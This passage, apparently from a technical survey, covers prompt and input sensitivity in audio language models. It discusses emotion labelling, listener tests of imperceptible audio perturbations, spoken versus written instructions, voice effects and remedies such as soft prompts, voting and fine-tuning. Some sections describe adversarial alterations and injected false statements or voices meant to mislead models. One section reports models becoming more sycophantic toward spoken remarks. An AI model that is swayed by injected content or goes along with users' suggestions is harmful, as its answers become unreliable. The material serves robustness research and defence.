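3. **Try several prompts on the pilot.** Write about five that make the same request, with small changes in wording and different label orders. Use a temperature of 0 and keep invalid answers as a separate category.
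4. **Measure two kinds of agreement.** Compare the prompts with each other, clip by clip, and compare each prompt with the human votes. Agreement among the listeners gives a realistic target. Also check how often each prompt produces each label, since a shift towards "neutral" can do more damage than scattered changes.
5. **Choose the prompts on one half of the pilot and check them on the other.** If five prompts were all 70 per cent accurate and made independent errors, the best of them on 200 clips would still score almost 74 per cent on average, through luck alone.
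6. **Label the full set with more than one prompt.** At the price Latif and colleagues paid, five passes over IEMOCAP would cost about 150 dollars. Send the clips on which the prompts disagree to people, along with a random sample of those on which they agree, because every prompt can share the same mistake.
7. **Keep the disagreements.** Store the human votes and the labels from each prompt in separate columns, with the exact prompts and the model version. A single final label hides the difference between an ambiguous voice and an unstable model.

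Four invented clips show why the columns need to be separate.

| Five listeners | Five prompts | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sad | 5 sad | Clear emotion | Accept the label |
| 3 sad, 2 neutral | 3 sad, 2 neutral | Ambiguous voice and a narrow margin | Keep the human split |
| 5 angry | 3 angry, 2 happy | Prompt sensitivity | Use the human label and examine the two prompts |
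| 5 sad | 5 neutral | A bias common to all the prompts | Use the human label and look for similar clips |

A majority vote across the prompts would give the second and third clips equally confident labels, though listeners disagreed only about the second. It would also give the fourth clip the wrong label with no sign of uncertainty. Someone training a classifier on the second clip can use the listeners' split, 60 per cent sad and 40 per cent neutral, as the label, so that the classifier learns that the voice is ambiguous.

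## Small changes to the sound itself

When two people speak the same prompt, such as "Translate this into German", their pitch, accent and pace differ, and they may use different rooms and microphones, so the audio encoder produces different vectors for the same words. Noise, speed and compression also affect the recording that the model has to analyse. People can hear most of these changes, so only some of the evidence concerns imperceptible ones.

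### What makes a change inaudible

A sound is inaudible when it is below the hearing threshold, the lowest level a person can detect in silence. People with good hearing can detect sounds from about 20 to 20,000 hertz, but the threshold is much higher near either end of that range.

A sound above the hearing threshold can still be inaudible if a louder one covers it. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey, calls this frequency masking. It works best when the two sounds are close in frequency and occur at about the same time.

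Researchers usually describe the size of an alteration by the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(A_signal / A_noise)

where the A's are the average amplitudes of the original recording and of whatever was added to it. An alteration with one hundredth of the signal's amplitude gives 20 × log₁₀(100) = 40, so it lies 40 decibels below the signal. At 20 decibels it has a tenth of the amplitude, and at 0 decibels the two are equally strong.

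Listeners may still hear the alteration at a ratio of 40 decibels, because the ratio is an average over the whole recording. If the alteration to a ten-second clip falls entirely within a pause of a tenth of a second, its power there is 100 times its average over the clip. It is then only 20 decibels below the clip's average level, and the pause contains no speech to mask it. Turning up the volume can also make a faint sound audible without changing the ratio.

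More elaborate measures can also be wrong. In *Audio Similarity is Unreliable as a Proxy for Audio Quality* (2022), the automatic measure PESQ rated a recording with compression damage closer to the original than one with white noise (3.31 against 2.57), but listeners judged the noisy recording closer.

An ABX test directly measures whether a listener can hear the difference between the original audio and an altered version. The listener hears both, then one of them again, and has to say which it was. Someone who guesses has only about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more of 20 trials right. But a listener who can detect the difference well enough to be right 60 per cent of the time would reach 15 in only about one test in eight, so a short test can easily miss a difference that people do hear.

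### Ordinary variation and deliberate alteration

Accents, traffic noise and cheap microphones all change a recording unintentionally, but someone can also compute an alteration to mislead the model. Tests of ordinary variation indicate how often a model is likely to fail in normal use, while tests of deliberate alterations show how badly it can fail. Research, including work surveyed by Luo and colleagues, has found that deliberate alterations can change the outputs of audio language models even when they are nearly inaudible.

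Few of these studies offer good evidence about what people hear. The largest listener test is in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where 112 students rated how noticeable the noise in each clip was, from 1 (completely imperceptible) to 7. Clean clips averaged 1.17 and altered ones 1.33. The change was evidently hard to hear, but these averages don't rule out that some students heard it. If every rating was 1 or 2, for example, 2s made up 17 per cent of the ratings for clean clips and 33 per cent of those for altered clips. The students also listened through ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which may not reproduce everything in the file that the model receives.

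An earlier study of speech recognisers, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), got a less favourable result. Its 25 listeners called 82 per cent of the original clips clean, but only 36 per cent of the clips altered using a model of human hearing to keep the change faint.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, added sounds outside the normal range of hearing to speech, which affected all six of the older models they tested at least slightly. They assumed that people could not hear the sounds because of their frequencies. Five people rated the models' answers, but they did not rate whether the added sounds were audible.

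None of the three studies shows that listeners could not tell the altered clips from the originals, though the students' ratings come closest.

### The same instruction, written and spoken

Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Do What I Say*, gave Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni the same instructions in writing and in speech. They collected ten versions of the instruction for each of nine tasks, in 11 languages, and had 19 people read them aloud into their own phones or laptops.

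| Task and measure | Phi-4, written | Phi-4, spoken | Qwen2.5-Omni, written | Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (word error rate, lower is better) | 16.69% | 332.41% | 12.60% | 17.08% |
| Speech translation (estimated quality) | 75.82 | 57.79 | 80.21 | 68.57 |
| Questions about a recording (similarity to the correct answer) | 36.49 | 11.16 | 27.85 | 27.12 |
| Summaries of speech (similarity to a reference) | 43.21 | 35.68 | 45.66 | 43.22 |

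Written instructions did better in every row. Phi-4 transcribed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-Omni when the instructions were written, but it was useless when they were spoken, because its transcripts then had at least 232 surplus words for every 100 in the correct text. The form of the instruction made almost no difference when the output was speech. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni's speech-to-speech translations scored 72.10 with written instructions and 72.08 with spoken ones.

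Poor recordings could explain part of the gap. To check this, Züfle and colleagues transcribed the spoken instructions with Whisper and found an overall word error rate of 12.72 per cent. They attribute the gap to the models' trouble following speech rather than to the quality of the recordings. That is convincing for Swedish, where the rate was 13 per cent, but less so for Dutch, where it was 26 per cent. Both languages had large gaps between written and spoken instructions for translation.

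A spoken prompt can also have more influence than a written one. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user suggests. It kept the spoken question the same and gave the user's follow-up remark as either text or synthetic speech. The models were more sycophantic when the remark was spoken. A developer who adds voice input to a product that was tested with typed prompts should therefore test it again.

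### Voices, accents and recording quality

Changing the speaker usually has a smaller effect than changing from text to speech. Wei and colleagues found that option order affected nine models more than the speaker's accent or gender did. With the options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on English questions was between 80 and 82 per cent for all six combinations of three accents and two voices. In Chinese it ranged from 62.75 to 66.75 per cent. The voices were synthetic, so real accents might have a larger effect.

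Models also differ in how much the speaker's voice affects their answers. *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a test of social bias in spoken questions, found that Qwen2-Audio's bias scores hardly changed with the speaker's gender or accent, while LLaMA-Omni's changed significantly. Answers that stay the same across voices can still be biased. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to give male-oriented answers even when the speaker was female.

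Züfle and colleagues found small differences in results between instructions read by men and by women, but neither group's recordings gave consistently better results. The test used only about two speakers per language, so it can't separate the effect of gender from that of a particular voice or microphone.

The same problem may affect robots that follow spoken commands. *Late Breaking Results* (2026) describes a robot-control model that completed 89.2 per cent of one set of tasks when it heard voices from its training, and 85.4 per cent when it heard unfamiliar accents. On a second set, the rates were 86.0 and 84.8 per cent. With 500 attempts per condition, a gap at least as large as the first would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if accent made no difference, so this is only weak evidence that accent affects performance.

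Noise seems to do more harm than changes in speed. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), which covers more than 100 languages and dialects, added white noise to recordings and also changed the speed of the speech. The louder noise, at 0 to 5 decibels, was about as strong as the speech. Models generally performed better under the changes in speed, though fast speech lowered Fun-Audio-Chat's performance on dialects by 8.8 per cent.

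Compressing audio can make a model less accurate on some types of question while barely changing its overall score. Ivry (2026), in *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, found such cases among four models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Suppose, for example, that a tenth of the questions are about tone of voice. If compression lowers accuracy on those by 30 points and does not affect the rest, overall accuracy falls by only three points. Ivry therefore proposes a limit on extra error, such as five points, that a compression method must meet for every type of question.

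Tests of complete voice assistants are less useful for identifying individual causes. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) includes speakers with different accents but does not isolate the effect of accent. It recommends that future tests vary one property of the sound at a time while keeping the task the same.

### AnchorPrompt: a trained prompt for damaged sound

A *soft prompt* is a set of input vectors that developers train instead of writing a prompt in words. Unlike the vectors of ordinary tokens, these can take any values and usually don't correspond to readable text. *AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) uses soft prompts to make audio language models steadier when the sound is damaged or the prompt is misleading.

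The researchers placed a soft prompt of eight learned vectors between the audio and the question and left the model's weights unchanged. First, the unmodified model answered each training question with the clean recording. The researchers then altered the recording or the question and trained the vectors to make the model give the same answer, using the same standard loss as *AHAMask*. This loss did not use the correct answers, so the soft prompt learned to preserve the model's answers whether or not they were right. For recordings that were silent or buried in noise, the target was "CANNOT DETERMINE".

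The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared the soft prompt with each model's original prompt and with a handwritten instruction to rely on audible evidence and decline to answer when there was too little. The table gives the results on SAKURA, a set of questions about animals, emotion, gender and language. Each pair of figures shows accuracy, then consistency, the percentage of questions for which the model's response was the same as with the clean input.

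| Model and condition | Original prompt | Handwritten instruction | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, clean (accuracy only) | 65.9 | 60.6 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, noise | 58.8 / 81.0 | 52.1 / 81.2 | 68.6 / 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, gaps | 58.8 / 78.2 | 52.1 / 79.0 | 68.5 / 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, false statement | 27.4 / 37.7 | 17.2 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, added voice | 29.5 / 38.7 | 26.8 / 37.7 | 68.2 / 76.3 |
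| Qwen3-Omni, clean (accuracy only) | 73.0 | 69.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni, noise | 68.9 / 84.4 | 65.8 / 84.4 | 78.1 / 88.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni, gaps | 63.3 / 76.6 | 59.9 / 77.1 | 74.0 / 83.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni, false statement | 36.8 / 47.3 | 35.0 / 46.8 | 80.2 / 90.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni, added voice | 40.0 / 47.9 | 38.4 / 47.0 | 73.6 / 79.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, clean (accuracy only) | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, noise | 61.4 / 77.8 | 63.3 / 78.5 | 64.3 / 81.5 |
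| Audio Flamingo 3, gaps | 60.0 / 81.2 | 60.5 / 81.6 | 60.8 / 84.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, false statement | 8.2 / 27.0 | 7.3 / 26.0 | 67.2 / 78.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, added voice | 21.8 / 40.0 | 22.5 / 38.7 | 52.1 / 68.3 |

The noise was at 10 and 0 decibels. The gaps were short silences covering 40 or 60 per cent of the recording (the paper calls this masking, but it is unrelated to masking in hearing). The false statement was a written sentence naming a wrong option, and the added voice spoke a wrong option within the recording.

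The soft prompt helped most against this injected text and speech, raising accuracy by 36 to 59 points across all three sets of questions when the prompt contained a false statement. The statement always named a wrong option, so part of that gain may have come from the models learning to avoid whichever option it named. That would explain why Qwen3-Omni did slightly better with a false statement than without one. Adding some true statements would show whether the models had learned to ignore such claims.

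When the audio had noise or gaps, the soft prompt changed Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by between −2.2 and +3.3 points. Mousavi and colleagues say this is because the model was already highly consistent under these conditions. That is true on two of the three sets of questions, but on the third, SAKURA, its answers changed more often under noise than those of either Qwen model.

Accuracy on clean recordings rose for six of the nine pairs of model and question set, by up to 9.2 points, and fell by at most 1.2 points for the others. The larger gains came mainly from fewer refusals. Qwen2.5-Omni originally declined to answer 16.2 per cent of the clean SAKURA questions and was right on about 79 per cent of the rest. With the soft prompt, it answered every question and was right on 75.1 per cent. Noise still lowered its accuracy by almost as much as before (6.5 points instead of 7.1), whereas Qwen3-Omni's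 loss shrank from 4.1 to 1.2 points.

The handwritten instruction lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in every condition because the model declined more questions, and it made little difference to the other two models. However, comparing it with the soft prompt on injected statements is unfair, because the soft prompt's training included false claims, while the instruction mentions noisy and incomplete recordings but not false claims.

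Mousavi and colleagues also tested reordered answer options and a strong echo, neither of which appeared in training. Consistency rose for eight of the nine pairs with reordered options and for seven with the echo, but no gain exceeded about four points. The benefit therefore carried over only weakly to new kinds of change. The study did not test reworded questions. Its results also don't show whether a soft prompt protects against inaudible changes, because noise at 10 decibels has about a third of the signal's amplitude, which anyone would notice.

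## Ways to make outputs less dependent on wording

Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's internals, which most users don't have. They can still choose the instruction, check the reply and run the same recording through the model more than once. These measures limit the errors that wording causes, but the model stays as sensitive as before. Developers who can train the model may be able to reduce its sensitivity, though results so far are mixed.

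### Choosing a prompt and keeping it

Sensitivity to wording matters more when people type their own requests, because the model has to handle wordings that nobody tested. Software that sends the same instruction with every recording needs only one good prompt.

One way to choose a prompt is to compare several on one set of labelled recordings and check the best on another, as in the procedure for emotion labels. Testing small edits of the leading candidates also helps. Suppose prompt A is 82 per cent accurate but falls to 60 per cent without its final colon, while prompt B is 80 per cent accurate and never falls below 78. A is better for software that always sends the exact text, and B for an instruction that people will retype or adapt.

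Most automated searches for good prompts look only for the highest accuracy, and small paraphrases of the prompts they find often cause large changes in performance, according to *Beyond Magic Words*, which concerns text models. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, however, Xie, Liang and colleagues found that prompts with higher average performance also varied less, across 132,000 prompt variants for text models. Some of this is expected, because a prompt with 98 per cent accuracy has little room to vary. They also say that specialist terms make prompts steadier, but Qwen2-Audio gave its worst translations when the prompt used the specialist abbreviation "S2TT".

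Before a written prompt is frozen, software can delete zero-width characters and collapse doubled spaces, which removes most of the risk from imperceptible changes. Some languages need an exception, such as Persian, which uses a zero-width character in correct spelling. Look-alike letters from other alphabets need a separate check.

Freezing a prompt means storing the exact instruction, system message and chat template, along with the model version and decoding settings. When the provider retires that version, the owner has to choose a prompt again. The long paraphrase that gave Qwen2.5-Omni its best transcripts gave Qwen2-Audio its worst, so a good prompt may not work as well after an upgrade. Freezing makes answers repeatable but doesn't correct them. SALMONN would have kept labelling gender no better than chance if its default prompt had been frozen.

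### Restricting the answer

A tolerant parser can extract a correct answer from a reply such as "The speaker is male" without extra model runs, but it must not read "The speaker is not male" as "male". It can't help when rewording the prompt changes which label the model chooses.

Software with access to a model's token scores can choose the most probable permitted label, so every answer is valid. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with ordinary generation on eight text models with up to 9 billion parameters. The tests used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied the capitals, separators and option numbering in the prompts. For every model, accuracy varied less across formats with this method. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats fell from 16 to 1.5 percentage points, and typical accuracy rose from 55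 to 66 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 5.5 to 3 points, and typical accuracy stayed at 63 per cent.

A generated answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, so some of the improvement probably came from eliminating replies in the wrong format. A parser that extracted the answer from each reply might have achieved part of that improvement.

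Restricting the answer doesn't remove a text prior, the head start that a prompt gives to one label. Batch calibration, another method in the same comparison, estimates this head start from a batch of B inputs and subtracts it:

adjusted score of label y for clip i = log P(y | clip i) − (1/B) Σⱼ log P(y | clip j)

Suppose a model must determine whether two recordings come from the same speaker. For four pairs, its score for "Yes" exceeds its score for "No" by 3, 2.5, 1 and 0.5, so it answers "Yes" every time. Calibration subtracts the average lead of 1.75, leaving 1.25, 0.75, −0.75 and −1.25, which changes the last two answers to "No". This is an improvement if the last two pairs have different speakers, but it creates two errors if the speakers match in all four pairs.

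Seleznyov and colleagues found that batch calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly narrowed the gap between the best and worst prompt formats for six. But when 90 per cent of the examples had the same label, its performance fell more than that of any other method they tested. It would therefore be a poor choice for a voice lock used mostly by its owner, unless the developer estimated the model's bias toward each label from a separate, balanced set of examples.

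### Voting over several prompts

Another option is to ask the same question in several ways and keep the most common answer. Suppose a task has two labels and three prompts are each 70 per cent accurate. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or 78.4 per cent of the time. If all three prompts fail on the same clips, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time, and two of the three runs were wasted. The vote can also do worse than the individual prompts. If the errors always come in pairs, two prompts are wrong together on 45 per cent of clips and the majority is right on only 55 per cent.

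For three prompts and two labels, the general rule is

vote accuracy = average accuracy + (a − b)/3

where a is the share of clips on which exactly one prompt is wrong and b is the share on which exactly two are. A pilot test on labelled clips therefore shows whether voting is worth the cost. The gain is usually limited, because paraphrases given to the same model tend to fail on the same clips. If any two prompts gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time, the three would disagree on only 22.5 per cent of clips, and voting could add at most 7.5 points.

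Voting reduces dependence on wording even when accuracy barely changes. On ten text tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues found that voting cut the average gap between best and worst accuracy from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3. Average accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each model.

Averaging the probabilities from several prompts is riskier than counting votes. Suppose three prompts give "Sad" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, with "Neutral" as the only alternative. A vote would choose "Sad" by two to one, but averaging would choose "Neutral" because the average probability of "Sad" is only 0.42. *Mind Your Format* (2024), which proposed averaging over prompt templates for text models, warns that one poor template can lower the accuracy of a small group. In the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, averaging narrowed the gap significantly for four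 of the eight models but also lowered accuracy.

There is also some evidence from audio, where *VoxEmo* (2026) combined the answers to five prompts for labelling emotion in speech. The combination consistently did better than the single direct prompt and made up for replies that software could not read. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having a spare answer when one prompt failed.

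*Leveraging Prediction Entropy for Automatic Prompt Weighting in Zero-Shot Audio-Language Classification* (2026) tested more elaborate voting, with 35 templates such as "A sound of" followed by a class name. A plain majority vote averaged 72.0 per cent accuracy across five datasets. Giving more weight to templates with more confident predictions raised this to 72.1 per cent, and dropping the least confident half of the templates raised it to 72.3 per cent, gains that hardly justify the extra work.

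The prompts in a vote should differ in ways that cancel known biases. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) asked audio models whether an utterance was a question or a statement, using six prompts that balanced the order of the two options. Six votes can tie, so such a set needs a tie-breaking rule. Rotating the options of a multiple-choice question and keeping the most common answer follows the same principle.

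Voting over repeated runs of one prompt reduces chance variation, but every run has the same wording, so a bad prompt still affects all of them. *VISA* (2026), an audio-reasoning system, samples three answers and keeps the majority answer. If all three differ, it runs the same prompt again at a temperature of 0.

Transcripts rarely match word for word, so a simple majority vote rarely works for them. One option is to keep the transcript with the lowest average word error rate against the others, which discards an isolated failure.

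### A trained projector for the prompt

Developers who build their own speech recogniser also have to choose its training prompt. In *Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They connected a speech encoder, WavLM-large, to a text model, Vicuna-7B, through a small speech projector and trained only the projector.

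The experiment used ten prompts and four datasets. The base prompt placed the speech before the request "Transcribe speech to text." Eight others changed the wording or the position of the speech, and the last was empty, so the language model received only the speech vectors. The datasets were LibriSpeech audiobooks (with a clean and a harder test set), CallHome telephone conversations, AMI meetings and a private collection of contact-centre calls.

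On CallHome, the word error rate ranged from 25.26 per cent with the best prompt to 29.26 per cent with the base prompt. The empty prompt gave 27.00 per cent, better than three of the nine written prompts. It also beat six of the nine on the harder LibriSpeech recordings but was worse than all nine on AMI. A system that only transcribes doesn't need a written prompt, because training can build the task into the speech vectors.

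A separate model was trained and tested with each prompt on each dataset. The four-point range on CallHome therefore reflects differences between separately trained models, and the study doesn't measure the effect of rewording a prompt after training. The results can help a developer choose a prompt for training, but they offer little guidance on how a user should phrase a request.

To improve on the written prompts, the researchers added a second small network, the prompt projector. It replaces the vector x of each prompt token with

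pp(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where the W's and b's are learned numbers and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The speech projector has the same form. The researchers froze the finished recogniser and trained only the prompt projector to make the correct transcripts more probable. The table shows the lowest and highest word error rates across the nine written prompts.

| Test set | Without prompt projector | With prompt projector | Best-to-worst gap, before and after |
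|---|---|---|---|
| Contact centre | 11.81–13.00% | 11.23–12.43% | 1.19 → 1.20 |
| CallHome | 25.26–29.26% | 24.73–26.52% | 4.00 → 1.79 |
| AMI | 13.36–13.86% | 12.74–13.42% | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.72–3.09% | 2.28–2.61% | 0.37 → 0.33 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 5.30–5.85% | 4.79–5.15% | 0.55 → 0.36 |

The projector lowered the error rate in 44 of 45 cases. The exception was one CallHome prompt, where the rate rose from 25.83 to 25.90 per cent. That increase is probably about ten words in the 1.5-hour test set, so it may well be due to chance.

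The last column only partly supports Burdisso and colleagues' conclusion that the projector also reduces variability. The gap between prompts more than halved on CallHome, hardly changed on the contact-centre calls and grew on AMI. They also write that the worst prompt with the projector beats the best prompt without it. For the base prompt, this is true on three of the five test sets, but not on CallHome (26.52 against 25.26 per cent) or AMI (13.42 against 13.36).

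Some of the improvement may come from the extra training and additional parameters. Training the speech projector for the same extra time would be a useful comparison. It is also unclear how much the prompt projector differs from a soft prompt such as the one Mousavi and colleagues trained. The prompt projector computes its vectors from the written prompt, but if it is trained on only one prompt, it receives the same few inputs every time and may just learn good vectors for those positions.

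The researchers leave open whether one projector could serve many prompts. To see whether it helps with rewording, they could train it on some wordings and test it on others, using the same recogniser throughout. The head masks in *AHAMask* avoid the problem by removing the written instruction, but each mask works only for the task it was trained on.

### Training on varied instructions

One remedy is to train the model on many wordings of each request. Stewart, Horawalavithana and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Surprisingly Fragile* with two older models, OFASys and Unified-IO 2, which handle images, video and speech. The audio test used questions about Wikipedia articles read by a synthetic voice. A text model wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the researchers trained on three of them in place of the original.

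The table gives BLEU scores out of 100 on questions held back from training. The ranges cover four ways of choosing the three paraphrases.

| Training | OFASys, original questions | OFASys, paraphrases | Unified-IO 2, original questions | Unified-IO 2, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Original questions | 16.7 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Paraphrases | 34–39 | 41–45 | 20–23 | 21–23 |

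Without extra training, both models scored so low that rewording the questions could hardly lower their scores further. Training on the original questions helped but left a gap between scores on the original and reworded questions. Training on paraphrases removed that gap and more than doubled the scores on the original wording. Using three paraphrases per question tripled the number of training examples, but repeating each original question three times gave substantially worse results, so the variety itself seems to have helped.

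Stewart and colleagues also report more stable performance, measured by the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For OFASys, this ratio fell from 2.39 to 1.05 with the best set of paraphrases. It fell because the mean nearly quadrupled, while the standard deviation grew from about 28 to 48 points. The ratio also combines variation between questions with variation between wordings. It is therefore weak evidence of stability, although the higher scores are good evidence that the training worked.

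In *ISA-Bench*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a more capable audio model, Qwen2-Audio, on varied instructions. The instruction-following rate rose by about 9 per cent for reworded descriptions and 56 per cent for new output formats, and it doubled for requests that combined several tasks. They don't say whether the first two figures are percentage points or relative increases.

The model also lost earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. After training on new descriptions and formats, it could fall back on a few replies like those in its training data, and after training on combined tasks, it could refuse to answer. Li and colleagues give no figures for these losses, so it is hard to judge whether the gains outweigh them. A developer who tries this should test the old tasks and instructions as well as the new ones.

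Tests on text models also suggest that varied training has limited benefits. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites earlier findings that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but does little to reduce prompt sensitivity. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four text models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. Training on several prompt templates usually beat training on one, but the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40 to 57 per cent of performance.

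How they grouped the examples mattered too. Training software adjusts a model's weights after each small batch of examples. For the smaller models, using only one template per batch worked most reliably. With Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a batch contained every template for the same example, different templates would have moved 57 to 64 per cent of the weights in opposite directions. Sadrieh and Štefánik think these conflicts explain why such batches worked less well. Two other, more complex methods, which reward similar outputs or similar internal vectors for equivalent prompts, mostly did no better than one template per batch.

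Lighter training may reduce this dependence even less. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned their eight text models on varied formats with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Accuracy rose considerably, but the gap between formats narrowed significantly for only one model.

*NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports a better result from NVIDIA. The accuracy of early Nemotron text models had varied by up to 15 points when identical questions were phrased differently. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the developers mixed 25 per cent standard prompts with 75 per cent varied ones, and the variation in accuracy roughly halved. They changed only the introductory wording, the answer format and the order of the parts, which may be easier to learn than the different templates in the study by Sadrieh and Štefánik. Keeping some standard prompts might also limit forgetting, though that would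 need a separate test.

### Keeping the language model unchanged

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the text model had before it learned to process sound. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by freezing both the audio encoder and the language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It trains only an adapter between the two, which has 131 million of the system's 8.8 billion parameters.

The language model, Llama, also generates its own training answers. The researchers first describe a recording in text, using its transcript ("If not me, then who?") and known details such as a sad female voice and very low volume. They add a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 7,000, and Llama answers from this description. They then replace the description with the recording and train the adapter until Llama gives the same answer. Because the answer is already in Llama's style, the adapter has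 to learn only what the recording contains.

Lu and colleagues trained several versions on 500,000 examples to see which parts of this method matter. The speech score is average accuracy on 48 classification tasks. The last column shows the relative change in instruction following compared with the original text model.

| Author of training answers | Prompts | Trained parts | Speech score | Instruction-following rate | Relative change |
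|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | Many | Adapter | 66.10 | 91.51% | −2.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | One | Adapter | 61.71 | 90.09% | −3.67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Many | Adapter | 58.18 | 90.92% | −2.79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | Many | Adapter and LoRA | 66.52 | 91.17% | −2.52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Many | Adapter and LoRA | 69.43 | 84.07% | −10.11% |

Using many prompts instead of one raised the speech score by 4.4 points but the instruction-following rate by only 1.4. Prompt variety therefore seems to have mattered less for following instructions than leaving the language model unchanged. Fine-tuning the model to imitate Qwen's answers (last row) gave the best speech score in the table but also the greatest loss of instruction following. Training on the same answers without LoRA broke down, and the model produced repetitive or meaningless text.

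The full model had an instruction-following rate of 93.89 per cent on Speech-IFEval, against 47.11 for Qwen2-Audio. Some of the same researchers created that test, but DeSTA2.5-Audio also followed instructions best overall in *ISA-Bench*, a test by a different group. A model can follow a format and still change its answer when the wording changes, and on some of the harder variations in *ISA-Bench*, DeSTA2.5-Audio's task scores were less robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that a written description can't capture every detail of a sound, so the adapter may never learn some of them.

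*JASTIN* (2026) is a model that rates audio quality from written instructions. When the researchers reworded the task description, its ratings were steadier than those of other models, except for ratings of background noise. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of JASTIN's training made it steadier.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Access needed | Cost | Evidence | What it leaves unsolved |
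|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and freeze the prompt and model version | The software that sends the prompt | Very low | Follows from how tokenisers and deterministic decoding work | A bad prompt stays bad; an upgrade requires a new choice |
| Choose a prompt on held-out recordings | Labelled recordings | One run per prompt and clip | Large differences between prompts in several audio tests | Other wordings may still fail |
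| Parse the reply | None | Very low | Recovers some answers in audio tests | Labels that change with the wording |
| Pick the most probable label | Token scores | Low | Steadier for all eight text models tested by Seleznyov and colleagues | A prompt's bias towards one label |
| Batch calibration | Token scores and a batch of inputs | Low | Narrower gap for six of eight text models | Unreliable when one label is much more common |
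| Vote over several prompts | None | One run per prompt | Two large text models; emotion in speech in *VoxEmo* | Errors that all the prompts share |
| Prompt projector | The model's weights | Training a small network | Fewer errors in 44 of 45 cases in the test by Burdisso and colleagues | Rewording a finished model's prompt is untested |
| Head mask or soft prompt | The model's internals | Training for each task or set of disturbances | Audio tests in *AHAMask* and by Mousavi and colleagues | Tasks without a mask; new kinds of change |
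| Fine-tuning on varied instructions | The model's weights | Large training set and retesting of old tasks | Better instruction following in the audio test by Li and colleagues; mixed results for text models | Forgetting, and a large gap between prompts in text models |
| Frozen language model with self-written answers | Control over how the model is built | Five days on eight A100 processors for DeSTA2.5-Audio | High instruction-following rates on two benchmarks | Sounds that text describes poorly; some harder rewordings |
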